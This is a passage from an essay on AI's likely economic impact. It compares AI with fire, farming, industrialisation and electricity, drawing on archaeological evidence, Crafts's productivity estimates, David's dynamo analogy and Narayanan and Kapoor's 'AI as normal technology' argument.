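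The main objection is about timing. If habitual fire began about 400,000 years ago, as Roebroeks and Villa think, it came some 1.5 million years after the smaller teeth and jaws it is supposed to explain. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) makes a similar objection about the brain, which began to expand before there is good evidence of controlled fire. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* (2023) adds that managing fire takes planning, which would have been difficult for hominins whose brains were hardly larger than those of apes. This is a problem for the idea that fire started the expansion, but less of one for *Homo erectus*. Sandgathe told Smithsonian magazine that a hominin able to make handaxes could probably also collect fire, and perhaps maintain it.

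Wrangham accepts that traces of fire are scarce before about 400,000 years ago, but replies with evidence from anatomy. Early *Homo* had such weak jaws and small teeth that he finds it hard to see how they could have lived on raw food. He also argues that if cooking had begun much later, bodies should have changed substantially at that time, but the changes seem too small.

But other ways of preparing food could explain the small teeth. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) cites experiments by Zink and Lieberman indicating that cutting food with stone tools reduces the need for chewing. On this account, *Homo erectus* specialised in hunting large animals and ate a lot of soft fat, and early fires served mainly to preserve the meat and protect it from other animals. People could then cook on the same fires without extra effort, as they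 apparently did with fish at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) suggests that pounding, slicing and fermenting food, along with collecting food already cooked by wildfires, could together account for the smaller teeth, jaws and guts and the larger brains.

Wrangham's argument about the later period is harder to answer. One possible response is that cooking mattered only after the first bodily changes. Davis and colleagues point to a steady increase in brain size between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, and think that being able to cook on demand may have contributed to it. This weaker claim fits the archaeology better, but something else would have to explain the body of *Homo erectus*.

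The new date from Wonderwerk gives Wrangham's argument only limited support. At its oldest, the fire there is only about 100,000 years later than the first *Homo erectus*, but bodies adapt to what a population eats regularly over many generations, and the researchers found no evidence of cooking in the cave. One of them, Yolanda Fernández-Jalvo, told Mehra that she rules it out. How much fire affected human evolution therefore remains uncertain. It may have created the human body as we know it, or it may have given a species that already had a fairly large brain more food, warmth and safety.

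### Whether people gained fire once or lost it repeatedly

By 350,000 to 200,000 years ago, fire use was more widespread in Europe, the Levant and Africa. Katharine MacDonald, Roebroeks and colleagues attribute its spread to people exchanging knowledge and skills through social networks (Leiden University, 2021). Researchers had thought that this kind of cultural diffusion began only about 70,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* started to disperse. The argument makes sense if fire became common in distant regions at about the same time, because separate inventions would probably have left more scattered dates. But younger sites tend to be better preserved, which could make fire seem to spread faster than it did.

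Some groups may have used fire and later lost it. Sandgathe and his colleagues studied Pech de l'Azé IV and Roc de Marsal, two caves in south-west France where Neanderthals lived, and found much less evidence of fire from cold periods than from mild ones. They later found a similar pattern in the proportion of burnt stone tools at other sites in France, Spain, Germany and the Czech Republic. This is surprising because people need fire most when it is cold. Sandgathe suggests that some Neanderthals could not make fire and depended on wildfires, which are rarer in cold climates because there is less lightning. The archaeologist Andrew Sorensen objected that Neanderthals would still have come across wildfires occasionally.

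*Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to test whether a group could lose its skills with fire. The group starts with *N* experts who know how to collect fire and keep it. The number of experts declines exponentially between wildfires and returns to *N* each time the group uses its skills. If the number falls below one before then, the skills are lost.

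If half of a group's *N* experts are lost every *h* years, the group can keep the ability through a gap between wildfires of *h* × log₂*N* years. Eight experts therefore last three halvings, and doubling their number to 16 adds only one more. This helps explain why the number of experts mattered least in the results. How irregularly wildfires occurred mattered most, since a single very long gap can be enough for a group to lose the ability. For most of the reasonable values that Arinyo i Prats and colleagues tried, a group was more likely to lose the ability than to keep it.

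The model makes Sandgathe's explanation plausible but cannot confirm it. It assumes that the group never learned to make fire and could not get embers from its neighbours. If MacDonald and Roebroeks are right about social networks, a group that lost its skills might have relearned them from another. Wood may also have been scarce in cold periods, so people who could make fire may have lit fewer or smaller fires. Evidence from Barnham complicates matters further, since it suggests that some early Neanderthals could make fire hundreds of thousands of years before others apparently went without it.

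Better evidence of loss comes from recent hunter-gatherers. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues cite a survey of 93 groups, several of which could not make fire when ethnographers studied them. The Onges and the Yuquí collected natural fire and kept it going as long as possible, and anyone whose fire went out borrowed a burning stick from a neighbour. The Sirionó remembered that they had once made fire by friction but no longer knew how. If all their fires went out, they raided nearby settlements for more. The southern Aché groups could still make fire by traditional methods in the 1970s, while the northern groups remembered only some of the details.

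These groups had lost the most advanced of the three abilities, making fire, but they still used fire. According to *Burn Selection* (2026), all preindustrial cultures of *Homo sapiens* have known how to make fire or at least maintain it. A group that could not make fire could keep using it as long as it could get more from a wildfire or another group.

### Firelight, talk and glue

Davis and colleagues argue that having fire all year gave people a place to gather and may have encouraged social evolution. They cite Wiessner's 2014 study of firelight talk among the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. Discover Magazine's *Over 400,000-Year-Old Evidence of Fire-Making Unearthed* reports a suggestion that socialising after dark helped people develop language and storytelling, and freed more of the day for hunting and making tools.

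This idea is reasonable, but the evidence comes mostly from living people. A hearth shows where a fire burned, and heated tools around it show that people were nearby, but neither shows whether they talked there. Fire may have contributed to larger brains and closer social ties, but these may also have made it easier for people to keep fires.

The evidence for fire's effect on technology is firmer. People heated birch bark to make tar, which they used to glue stone points to wooden shafts. Stone points that were probably spear tips were widespread from Africa to Eurasia by about 243,000 to 191,000 years ago. Fire resembles a general-purpose technology in this respect, because it made other inventions possible long after people first used it.

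### How long the change took

The table converts the main intervals into generations, assuming 25 years for each. It uses 400,000 years ago as a round date for Barnham.

| Interval | Years | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderwerk's deeper layer, at its oldest (1.79 million years ago), to fire-making at Barnham | 1,390,000 | 1,390,000 ÷ 25 = 55,600 |
| The same layer, at its youngest (1.07 million years ago), to Barnham | 670,000 | 670,000 ÷ 25 = 26,800 |
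| Repeated fires at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov (780,000 years ago) to Barnham | 380,000 | 380,000 ÷ 25 = 15,200 |
| Barnham to more widespread use of fire (350,000 to 200,000 years ago) | 50,000 to 200,000 | 2,000 to 8,000 |

These figures are rough, since they measure the time between finds rather than inventions. People may have made fire long before Barnham. Even so, the shortest interval in the table is about 2,000 generations, compared with roughly 400 for the 10,000 years or so since people began to farm. The change could be called quick only by the standards of prehistory. People were still making handaxes at Barnham more than 600,000 years after *Homo erectus* left them at Wonderwerk.

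The transition was too slow for anyone to notice. People would have noticed their own camp gaining or losing fire, and the Sirionó remembered a skill they no longer had. But no one could have seen teeth or brains change over thousands of generations, or known that a fire at one camp was part of a change that would affect all later humans. In MacAskill's terms, the period was therefore pivotal but not influential.

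The discovery of fire was not a single event either. Gowlett's title calls it "a long and convoluted process", which fits the evidence from all three sites. In a press release quoted by Discover Magazine, Davis called the ability to create and control fire one of the most important turning points in human history, and said that Barnham had pushed its date back by some 350,000 years, or 14,000 generations. That revision applies only to making fire. The dates for using and keeping fire come from other sites, and a new excavation could change any of these dates again.

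The change also became irreversible only gradually. A small group could lose the ability to make fire, or perhaps go without fire for a long time, and early Europeans seem to have lived without using it regularly. People could no longer practically give up fire once they depended on it everywhere for food and warmth. By then, knowledge of fire was so widespread that a group without it could usually get it from another group.

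## Farming and the Industrial Revolution as the yardsticks for AI

In *Unravelling domestication*, the archaeologists Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) put the domestication of plants and animals "on a par with" stone tools and the mastery of fire. But Karnofsky and others who define transformative AI compare it with farming and industry, not with fire. The most likely reason is that researchers can measure the effects of farming and industry. They can compare seeds, villages and skeletons from before and after farming began, and they have records of wages, prices and output for industry. Nobody knows how far fire changed the human body or how many more people it allowed to survive.

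Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also chose the Industrial Revolution because the growth that began in Britain has sustained itself to the present, whereas earlier periods of flourishing, which historians call "efflorescences", did not last. They quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the change "a phase transition" after which the old parameters of the economy no longer hold.

### Where and how fast farming began

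People in many places began to farm without learning it from one another. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 independent centres on most continents. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* includes China, the Fertile Crescent, Mesoamerica, the Andes, sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America in its list. Most of the dates fall between about 12,000 and 9,000 years ago or between about 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. Maize goes back about 9,000 years in Mexico. It was only partly domesticated when it reached South America about 6,500 years ago, and people in several places there finished domesticating it over the next 2,500 years.

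A domesticated species has evolved to live with people. The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when ripe and scatter their seeds, while domestic ears stay whole until someone threshes them. This helps the farmer, but the plant can no longer sow itself. According to Larson and colleagues, the change took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice, or 80 to 160 human generations of 25 years. Some researchers had suggested that it could happen within 100 to 200 years.

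Nobody needed to plan domestication. When people cut the stalks with sickles, they lost the seeds that fell, so the seed they sowed came more and more from plants that held on to their seeds. Crops that people picked one plant at a time may have changed faster, because growers could choose the plants they liked. One species of squash had lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first evidence of its domestication.

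New work in Jordan suggests that the earliest cultivation was also unlike later farming. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, studied two sites 25 kilometres apart, Sharara and el-Hemmeh. People lived at el-Hemmeh from about 9400 to 8700 BC and again from about 7500 to 7000 BC. Wild cereal ears shatter when ripe, leaving a smooth scar where they break, while threshing domesticated ears leaves a rough one. The team used these scars to determine that the barley and emmer wheat were wild in the earlier period and domesticated in the later one.

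At el-Hemmeh, the share of large barley grains was similar in both periods, although archaeologists have often treated large grains as a sign of domestication. Judging by carbon isotopes, which reflect how much water a plant had, larger grains tended to have grown in wetter conditions. Water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size. Whitlam and colleagues conclude that the plants first responded to where and how people grew them, without genetic change, and that tillage did not cause the larger grains.

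Becoming dependent on crops took longer still. *Between domestication and civilization* dates the end of cereal domestication to about 7500–7000 BC in Western Asia and about 4500–4000 BC in China. Gillis and colleagues, however, report that Chinese millet and rice were only beginning to adapt at about that time, so the dates depend on which stage researchers mean. In East Asia, isotopes in human bones link diets with more grain to denser villages by about 5,000 years ago.

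Archaeologists still disagree about how far people intended the move to farming. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a shift over the past decade towards models in which domestication was slow and unconscious, but no consensus. They object to saying that people "domesticated" a crop, because the verb suggests a deliberate act. Researchers also disagree about why people gave up hunting and gathering. Proposed causes include changes in climate, population pressure and competitive feasting, but *Let's go fishing* reports that no single approach has won general support.

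Whether the transition to farming was fast depends on the comparison. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* calls domestication exceptionally fast from an evolutionary perspective. Larson and colleagues found that domesticated species generally evolved no faster than wild ones. Human societies changed quickly compared with the more than 95% of our species' history that people spent as hunter-gatherers, but no one could have seen more than a small fraction of the change in their lifetime.

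### The health of early farmers

Many early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. Archaeologists judge this mostly from short stature, porous patches in the skull, and defects in tooth enamel that form during childhood. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining stature in 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. In the Nile Basin, the frequency of enamel defects rose from about 40% to 70% when farming arrived, according to research cited in *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) compared 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe, and its subtitle describes a gradual recovery there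 over 6,000 years.

*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives the usual explanation, which is that early farmers faced a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients, and caught more infections because they lived in settled communities.

However, the evidence from height is weaker than it looks. Some populations stayed the same height or grew taller, and *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that in many regions bodies became smaller before anyone farmed. Genes also account for some of the fall. Using ancient DNA, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived, so early European farmers would probably have been shorter even on the same diet. The skull lesions are hard to interpret because,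 as *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* notes, doctors rarely record them, which left archaeologists with little evidence from living people about what they mean. Genes for height can't explain the enamel defects, though. Farming probably did make people sicker in many places, but not everywhere, and nobody can say with confidence by how much.

Populations still grew. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes the general pattern as a population "boom" accompanied by worse health. A way of life can spread because it lets people raise more children, even if those children grow up smaller and sicker. Farming also produced surpluses that some people could control, and *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* links farming to greater social inequality and more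 illness.

On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably with farming and is higher now than ever before, although he says he could easily change his mind. A change "comparable to" farming could therefore leave most people worse off for thousands of years and still meet his definition of transformative.

### Muehlhauser's six measures

The evidence on the Industrial Revolution is good enough to chart. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a study he published as a personal project in 2017, Muehlhauser looked for measures of human well-being that go back to 1000 BC and settled on six.

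| Measure | Before about 1800 | Afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | About 25 to 30 years | About 66 years by 2000 | Early values follow historians' general impression |
| Output per person, in 1990 international dollars | 90 to 200 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 | Early values are rough estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | Steep fall | Estimates start in 1820 |
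| Energy captured per person | Very slow rise | Steep rise just after 1800 | Covers only the leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Small differences between periods | Far higher | Same regions only, and a relative score |
| Share of people living in a democracy | 0.69% in 1800 | Steep rise | Ratings start in 1800, and earlier years count as zero |

Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity, a strange measure of well-being, as a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly people and goods. Armies also kept unusually good records, and wars test which side is more powerful.

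All six lines bend sharply soon after 1800. To show how much changes can vary in size, Muehlhauser gives the example of a universal cure for cancer, which would add only about 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. By comparison, world life expectancy has risen by about 36 years since before industrialisation.

He acknowledges that he had no long-run data on happiness or social relationships, and that he abandoned an attempt to chart slavery, which he thought might be the best measure of political freedom. He also assumes that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the bend, and calls that assumption "quite plausibly wrong".

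The flat part of the chart is less reliable than the steep part. For life expectancy, poverty and democracy, Muehlhauser drew a smooth line or entered zeros where he had no yearly figures, so the flatness before 1800 is partly his assumption. He had better estimates for output per person, and that line moves up and down a good deal. But even its highest early value, 200 dollars, is less than a thirtieth of the figure for 2000, and no plausible correction would close that gap. The bend also doesn't depend on the choice of scale, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find it in output and war-making capacity on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances mean equal percentage changes. It is unsettled whether the Industrial Revolution also departed from the longer trend in economic growth, and AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) takes no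 position.

### Slow growth in industrial Britain

On a chart that covers 3,000 years, a change spread over several generations looks like a sudden leap. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830, while most of Muehlhauser's lines bend between 1800 and 1880. Economic historians have found that growth during the revolution was surprisingly slow.

Harley (2009, first printed in 1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, built new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied. This implies that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as people had assumed, so Britain was already fairly industrial before the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, restated this view for the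 economy as a whole. Their estimates imply that output per worker grew by 0.38% a year between 1780 and 1830, or about a fifth in total. Crafts later revised the figures to include new findings on employment, which showed that industrial productivity had grown faster than he and Harley had thought, but he judged that their account "remains basically intact". Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, found that productivity growth did not peak until the third quarter of the nineteenth century, and peaked again in the third quarter of the twentieth.

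His method is growth accounting. It takes the growth of output and subtracts the growth of labour, capital and land, each weighted by its share of national income. What remains is growth in total factor productivity, meaning output that people gained by using the same inputs better. For 1770 to 1800, Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, has output growing at 1.2% a year:

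1.2 − (0.6 × 0.9) − (0.2 × 1.2) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32% a year

The same calculation gives 0.38% for 1800 to 1830 and 0.64% for 1830 to 1860. The famous inventions at first affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4% of workers.

Steam took even longer to matter, and its largest effect came nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent. Crafts estimates that it added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and the more efficient high-pressure engines became widespread only in the second half of the century.

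Even slow growth was an achievement. Between 1770 and 1820, Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year, but the older economy could sustain only about 0.5% without wages falling. By 1820, the population was about 35% larger than it would have been at that rate. In the past, each extra 1% of population had lowered wages by about 0.7%, so real wages should have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by about 12%. The old relationship between population and wages had broken down decades before living standards rose much.

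### Why Britain, and whether it could have happened elsewhere

Muehlhauser writes that historians agree industrialisation needed several things at once but disagree about which. The economist Robert Allen argues that steam power could not have developed without cheap coal. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of progress, finds Allen's argument one of the most convincing but thinks explanations based on steam and coal are too narrow, because the revolution was part of broader and longer trends. Crafts's figures give Crawford some support, because if steam contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830, cheap coal may explain the steam age but not how industrialisation began.

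The ancient Mediterranean is the usual test case. Muehlhauser notes that Archimedes tested mathematical predictions by experiment, Heron built a working steam engine, and someone made an analogue computer, yet no industrial revolution followed. The history blog ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) similarly asks which preconditions the Roman Empire's economy lacked.

Farming began independently at least 11 times, so it probably did not depend on one lucky accident. It is harder to tell whether industrialisation did, because it started independently only once, in Britain, and other countries could then copy it. Historians therefore can't say how close China or Rome came to industrialising, or whether a world without Britain would have industrialised a century later or never.

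### How long wages lagged

Economists who worry about AI and jobs often cite "Engels' pause", Allen's name for the early nineteenth century, when wages stagnated while output grew. In a 2019 book, Carl Benedikt Frey wrote that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. Crafts thinks this exaggerates the gap. He says the method behind the 46% figure should give 39%, and that newer data give the following levels, with 1770 set at 100.

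| Year | Earnings relative to the cost of living | Output per worker | Earnings relative to the price of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 109.3 | 113.8 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 115.9 | 112.2 |
| 1830 | 114.3 | 124.7 | 124.3 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 143.9 | 139.8 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 154.3 | 165.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 164.1 | 167.1 |

The cost-of-living column shows what workers could buy, which fell well behind output after 1820 and had almost caught up by 1850. But someone who worked from 1800 to 1830 would have seen average real earnings rise by less than 5% in total, mainly because there was little growth to share.

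The last column shows what labour cost employers compared with what they sold. Crafts uses it to work out labour's share of national income, which is the real wage in this sense divided by output per worker. He starts from a share of 55.8% in 1800, so for 1840 the calculation is:

55.8% × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 59.2%

Using the cost-of-living column instead would give 51.3%, a fall rather than a rise. Allen had only that kind of wage series in 2009, and found that labour's share dropped to 44.4% by 1860. Crafts puts it at 60.2%. Profits did take a much larger share than before, but mostly at the expense of landowners. Economists still use several wage series, so the dispute isn't quite over, but two recent ones show wages growing faster than Allen's, which would make the lag even shorter.

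National averages don't show what happened to particular workers. Handloom weavers prospered at first because machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Workers whose jobs benefit from AI today could take this as a warning, because the same wave of technology first raised the weavers' pay and later destroyed their trade.

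Crafts concludes that anyone who wants a precedent for rapid automation that badly hurts labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". This is only mildly reassuring, because while Britain's experience gives no reason to think such a fall is inevitable, productivity grew so slowly there that it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI replaced workers quickly.

### Muscle, thought and language

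Steam engines replaced muscle, whereas AI replaces or assists thought. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, therefore argue that AI has more in common with writing and printing. Writing let people store knowledge outside their heads, printing let them copy it cheaply, and AI can also analyse it and produce more. Fang, Tao and Li note that Socrates, in Plato's account, feared that writing would ruin people's memories, but it let people think about more than they could remember.

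They express the idea as an equation. Cognitive productivity *P* depends on human mental capacity *C*, accessible knowledge *K* and effort *E*:

*P* = *A* × *C*^α × *K*^β × *E*^γ, where α + β + γ = 1

*A* stands for the general efficiency of institutions and technology. Writing and printing increase knowledge (*K*), while AI multiplies capacity (*C*) and effort (*E*). Suppose the exponents are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and AI doubles both capacity and effort. Output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62, and doesn't double because knowledge stays the same. Fang and colleagues count the change as a revolution if this kind of factor passes a threshold, but they don't specify the threshold or estimate any of the numbers. The equation also leaves out their most important claim, that AI creates new knowledge, because AI never raises *K* in it.

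The comparison with language helps describe what AI does, but it is less useful for predicting how large the effect will be. Muehlhauser's chart includes the arrival of printing in fifteenth-century Europe, and none of his six lines bends there. Writing predates the period the chart covers, and spoken language is so old that its effects are even harder to measure than those of fire. Printing may well have helped make industrialisation possible, but if so, its full effect came centuries later and in combination with much else. If AI resembles printing more than steam, that is a reason to expect a longer delay before its full effect.

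Fang and colleagues expect the opposite because AI spreads through networks that already exist. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, while steam took decades to spread. But the number of users doesn't show how much more they produce. Britain had working steam engines for generations before they made much difference to output, and businesses may likewise need time to reorganise around AI. The best argument that AI will be quicker is that, unlike an engine or a printing press, it can do some of the reorganising itself.

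The slogan also overstates the division between muscle and thought. The power loom replaced weavers' skill as well as their strength. Still, when machines took over manual work, people could move into jobs that relied more on their minds. The share of British families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. If AI does mental work more cheaply than people can, displaced workers will find it harder to make a similar move. Fang and colleagues think AI's promise lies in complementing human abilities, but that requires people to keep doing some of the work better or more cheaply than AI.

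## Electricity and the view of AI as a normal technology

Electricity, like steam, worked for decades before it raised output much. Both are general-purpose technologies, a concept that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg formulated in 1995. Such a technology has new uses and also combines with older technologies to renew existing industries. Electricity made the household refrigerator possible, and it changed how factories produced goods they already made.

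A general-purpose technology does little by itself. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David lists what has to accompany one: new buildings, equipment, skills, regulations, habits and tastes, and new forms of organisation and legal property. He thought that putting all this in place typically takes "decades, rather than years".

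### The dynamo in American factories

David's main example is the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He first used it to explain a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". David replied in *Computer and Dynamo* that the history of electricity made this much less surprising.

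Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network. Factories had hardly begun to use it. David gives these figures for American manufacturing:

| Date | Electric share of mechanical power |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | Well under 0.5% |
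| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1920s | Passes 50% |

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed. Builders arranged the work on several floors around the engine. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that the first owners to electrify usually replaced only the engine, which brought almost no measurable gain. The large gains came from the "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then remove the heavy overhead shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them.

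That usually meant a new factory, and many owners had a good reason to wait. *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it did not pay to replace steam- and water-powered plants that still worked.

The unit drive spread in the 1920s, and David found that its spread was strongly associated with a surge in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. Some of the surge may have had other causes, since electricity's overall share of factory power passed 50% in the same decade. The gains came about 40 years after the first generating stations.

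Electricity's effect is harder to see in the economy as a whole. Abramovitz and David estimated that total factor productivity grew by close to 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, at almost the same rate before and after 1929. Electricity may have kept growth going without speeding it up. If AI is similar, it could reorganise most workplaces without changing the long-run growth rate much.

Part of the delay may also be a measurement error. David argues that in the early years of a new technology, people put much of their effort into new and better products, whose benefits official figures tend to miss.

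David called the usual mistake about such technologies "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness. Enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When progress falls short of their hopes, other people dismiss the technology, which he thought was equally wrong.

### From invention to adaptation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They also mean the phrase as advice, because they think people can and should keep control of AI as they do of other tools.

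They argue that a new technology changes the economy only after passing through several stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can proceed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) counts four stages and uses software development as his example. The electrical examples below combine his account with David's.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software development |
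|---|---|---|
| Methods | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models |
| Products | Motors and appliances | Agents that write code |
| Early adoption | Owners put an electric motor in place of the steam engine | Programmers experiment, then work out more careful methods |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild factories around separate motors | Unknown, perhaps software made for each person or team |

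People don't use a language model directly, just as they don't use electricity directly. Somebody has to turn the model into a product first, and then users have to learn what the product is good for. Adaptation is slowest because whole industries have to change how they train people, divide up work and assign responsibility, and governments may have to change laws. Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, and in July 2026 he said it had not really started, even in software, where people adopted agents early.

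People who compare AI to fire claim that its effects will be large, that they will come suddenly, and that AI breaks with the pattern of earlier technologies. Narayanan accepts the first claim, calling AI a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution". That scale puts AI above electricity in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's ranking and meets Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny the other two claims.

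The second denial has limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents its scenario as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also makes no prediction about what would come after that scenario, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have usefully predicted electricity or computers. This leaves open the possibility that AI will eventually have no equal.

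*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* questions the name for a similar reason. It interprets Narayanan's comments as describing a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that can substitute for people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, "normal" is the wrong word. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't address the argument about speed.

### How fast people have adopted AI

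AI has reached people much faster than electricity did because they already had the necessary devices and internet connections, whereas electricity first required generating stations and wires. But a technology can spread quickly and still take decades to matter. According to David, the share of American factory power supplied by motors that drove individual machines grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. That rate doubles the share about every three years, but it started so low that it did not reach half until the 1920s. Computers later spread through American business at almost exactly the same rate in their early years.

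Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* separates how many firms and workers adopt AI from how deeply it changes their work. User numbers measure only adoption, so someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as much as someone who has handed it half their job.

Several observers in 2026 thought the changes were still shallow. In September, *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and suggested that the revolution could take a century. Lambert accepts comparisons with the Industrial Revolution on scale, but points out that AI has given most people few tangible new goods. In November, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way". David's account would lead us to expect this during a transition, when firms spend heavily on experiments,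 some of which lead nowhere.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, Vinsel (2026) describes the adoption of generative AI so far as "totally normal, and boring even". This is a judgement about the pattern of adoption, not a count of users. He draws on research finding that most people wait to take up a new tool until it is obviously useful and, if cost is a problem, until it gets cheaper. He told his audience that AI tools were clearly useful for historical research, so he doesn't think people hold back because AI doesn't work.

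Programmers have adopted AI agents particularly quickly, so software is the field to watch for job losses. Narayanan and his colleagues examined companies that blamed AI for laying off programmers and found that every one was under financial pressure. Other occupations have also fared better than people expected. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was nearly as good as human translation almost a decade ago. Narayanan attributes this to rising demand as work gets cheaper, which helps workers only while AI can't do the whole job.

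Another reason for slow adoption is that AI agents still fail unpredictably. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. But if it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, the company has to check everything. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these two cases. When the team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, it found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of the 2025 essay, adds that the easier a task is to turn into a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work.

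If reliability is the main obstacle, though, electricity is a less useful precedent. Factory owners waited because rebuilding was expensive, not because motors were unreliable. Engineers could make AI agents reliable much sooner than industries could change their habits, and adoption might then speed up.

### What software still has to change

Factory owners often had to abandon working buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, and David thought this cost mattered most. It is much lower for AI because firms can install new software without abandoning their buildings.

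Personal computers didn't need new buildings either, which is a reason not to make too much of this. By the end of the 1980s, general-purpose machines had largely replaced dedicated word processors and other computers built for one task. People used them to produce more and better-looking documents, but David found that the machines had done very little to change how people organised work or how productive groups were. Businesses found it easiest to fit them into existing routines, much as factory owners had fitted electric motors to existing shafts.

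Narayanan sees something similar in programming today. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. AI is speeding up the coding, but that was only about a third of the work. If coding becomes ten times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes:

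2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 10) = 0.70 of the original time

The programmer then gets about 1.43 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the figure would be only 1.5. Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing as the coding shrinks.

The calculation explains why an impressive tool can have a modest effect, but it applies only as long as coding is the only task AI speeds up. There is no obvious reason why software that can write code could not also help test it or work out what customers want.

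### Whether AI can do the reorganising

Unlike the electric motor and the other general-purpose technologies David studied, AI might be able to redesign the factory around itself. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any particular thing that a person can, including managing other AIs. To train AI to do a job, theahura proposes paying people to be recorded doing it, then adding the recordings to the next round of training.

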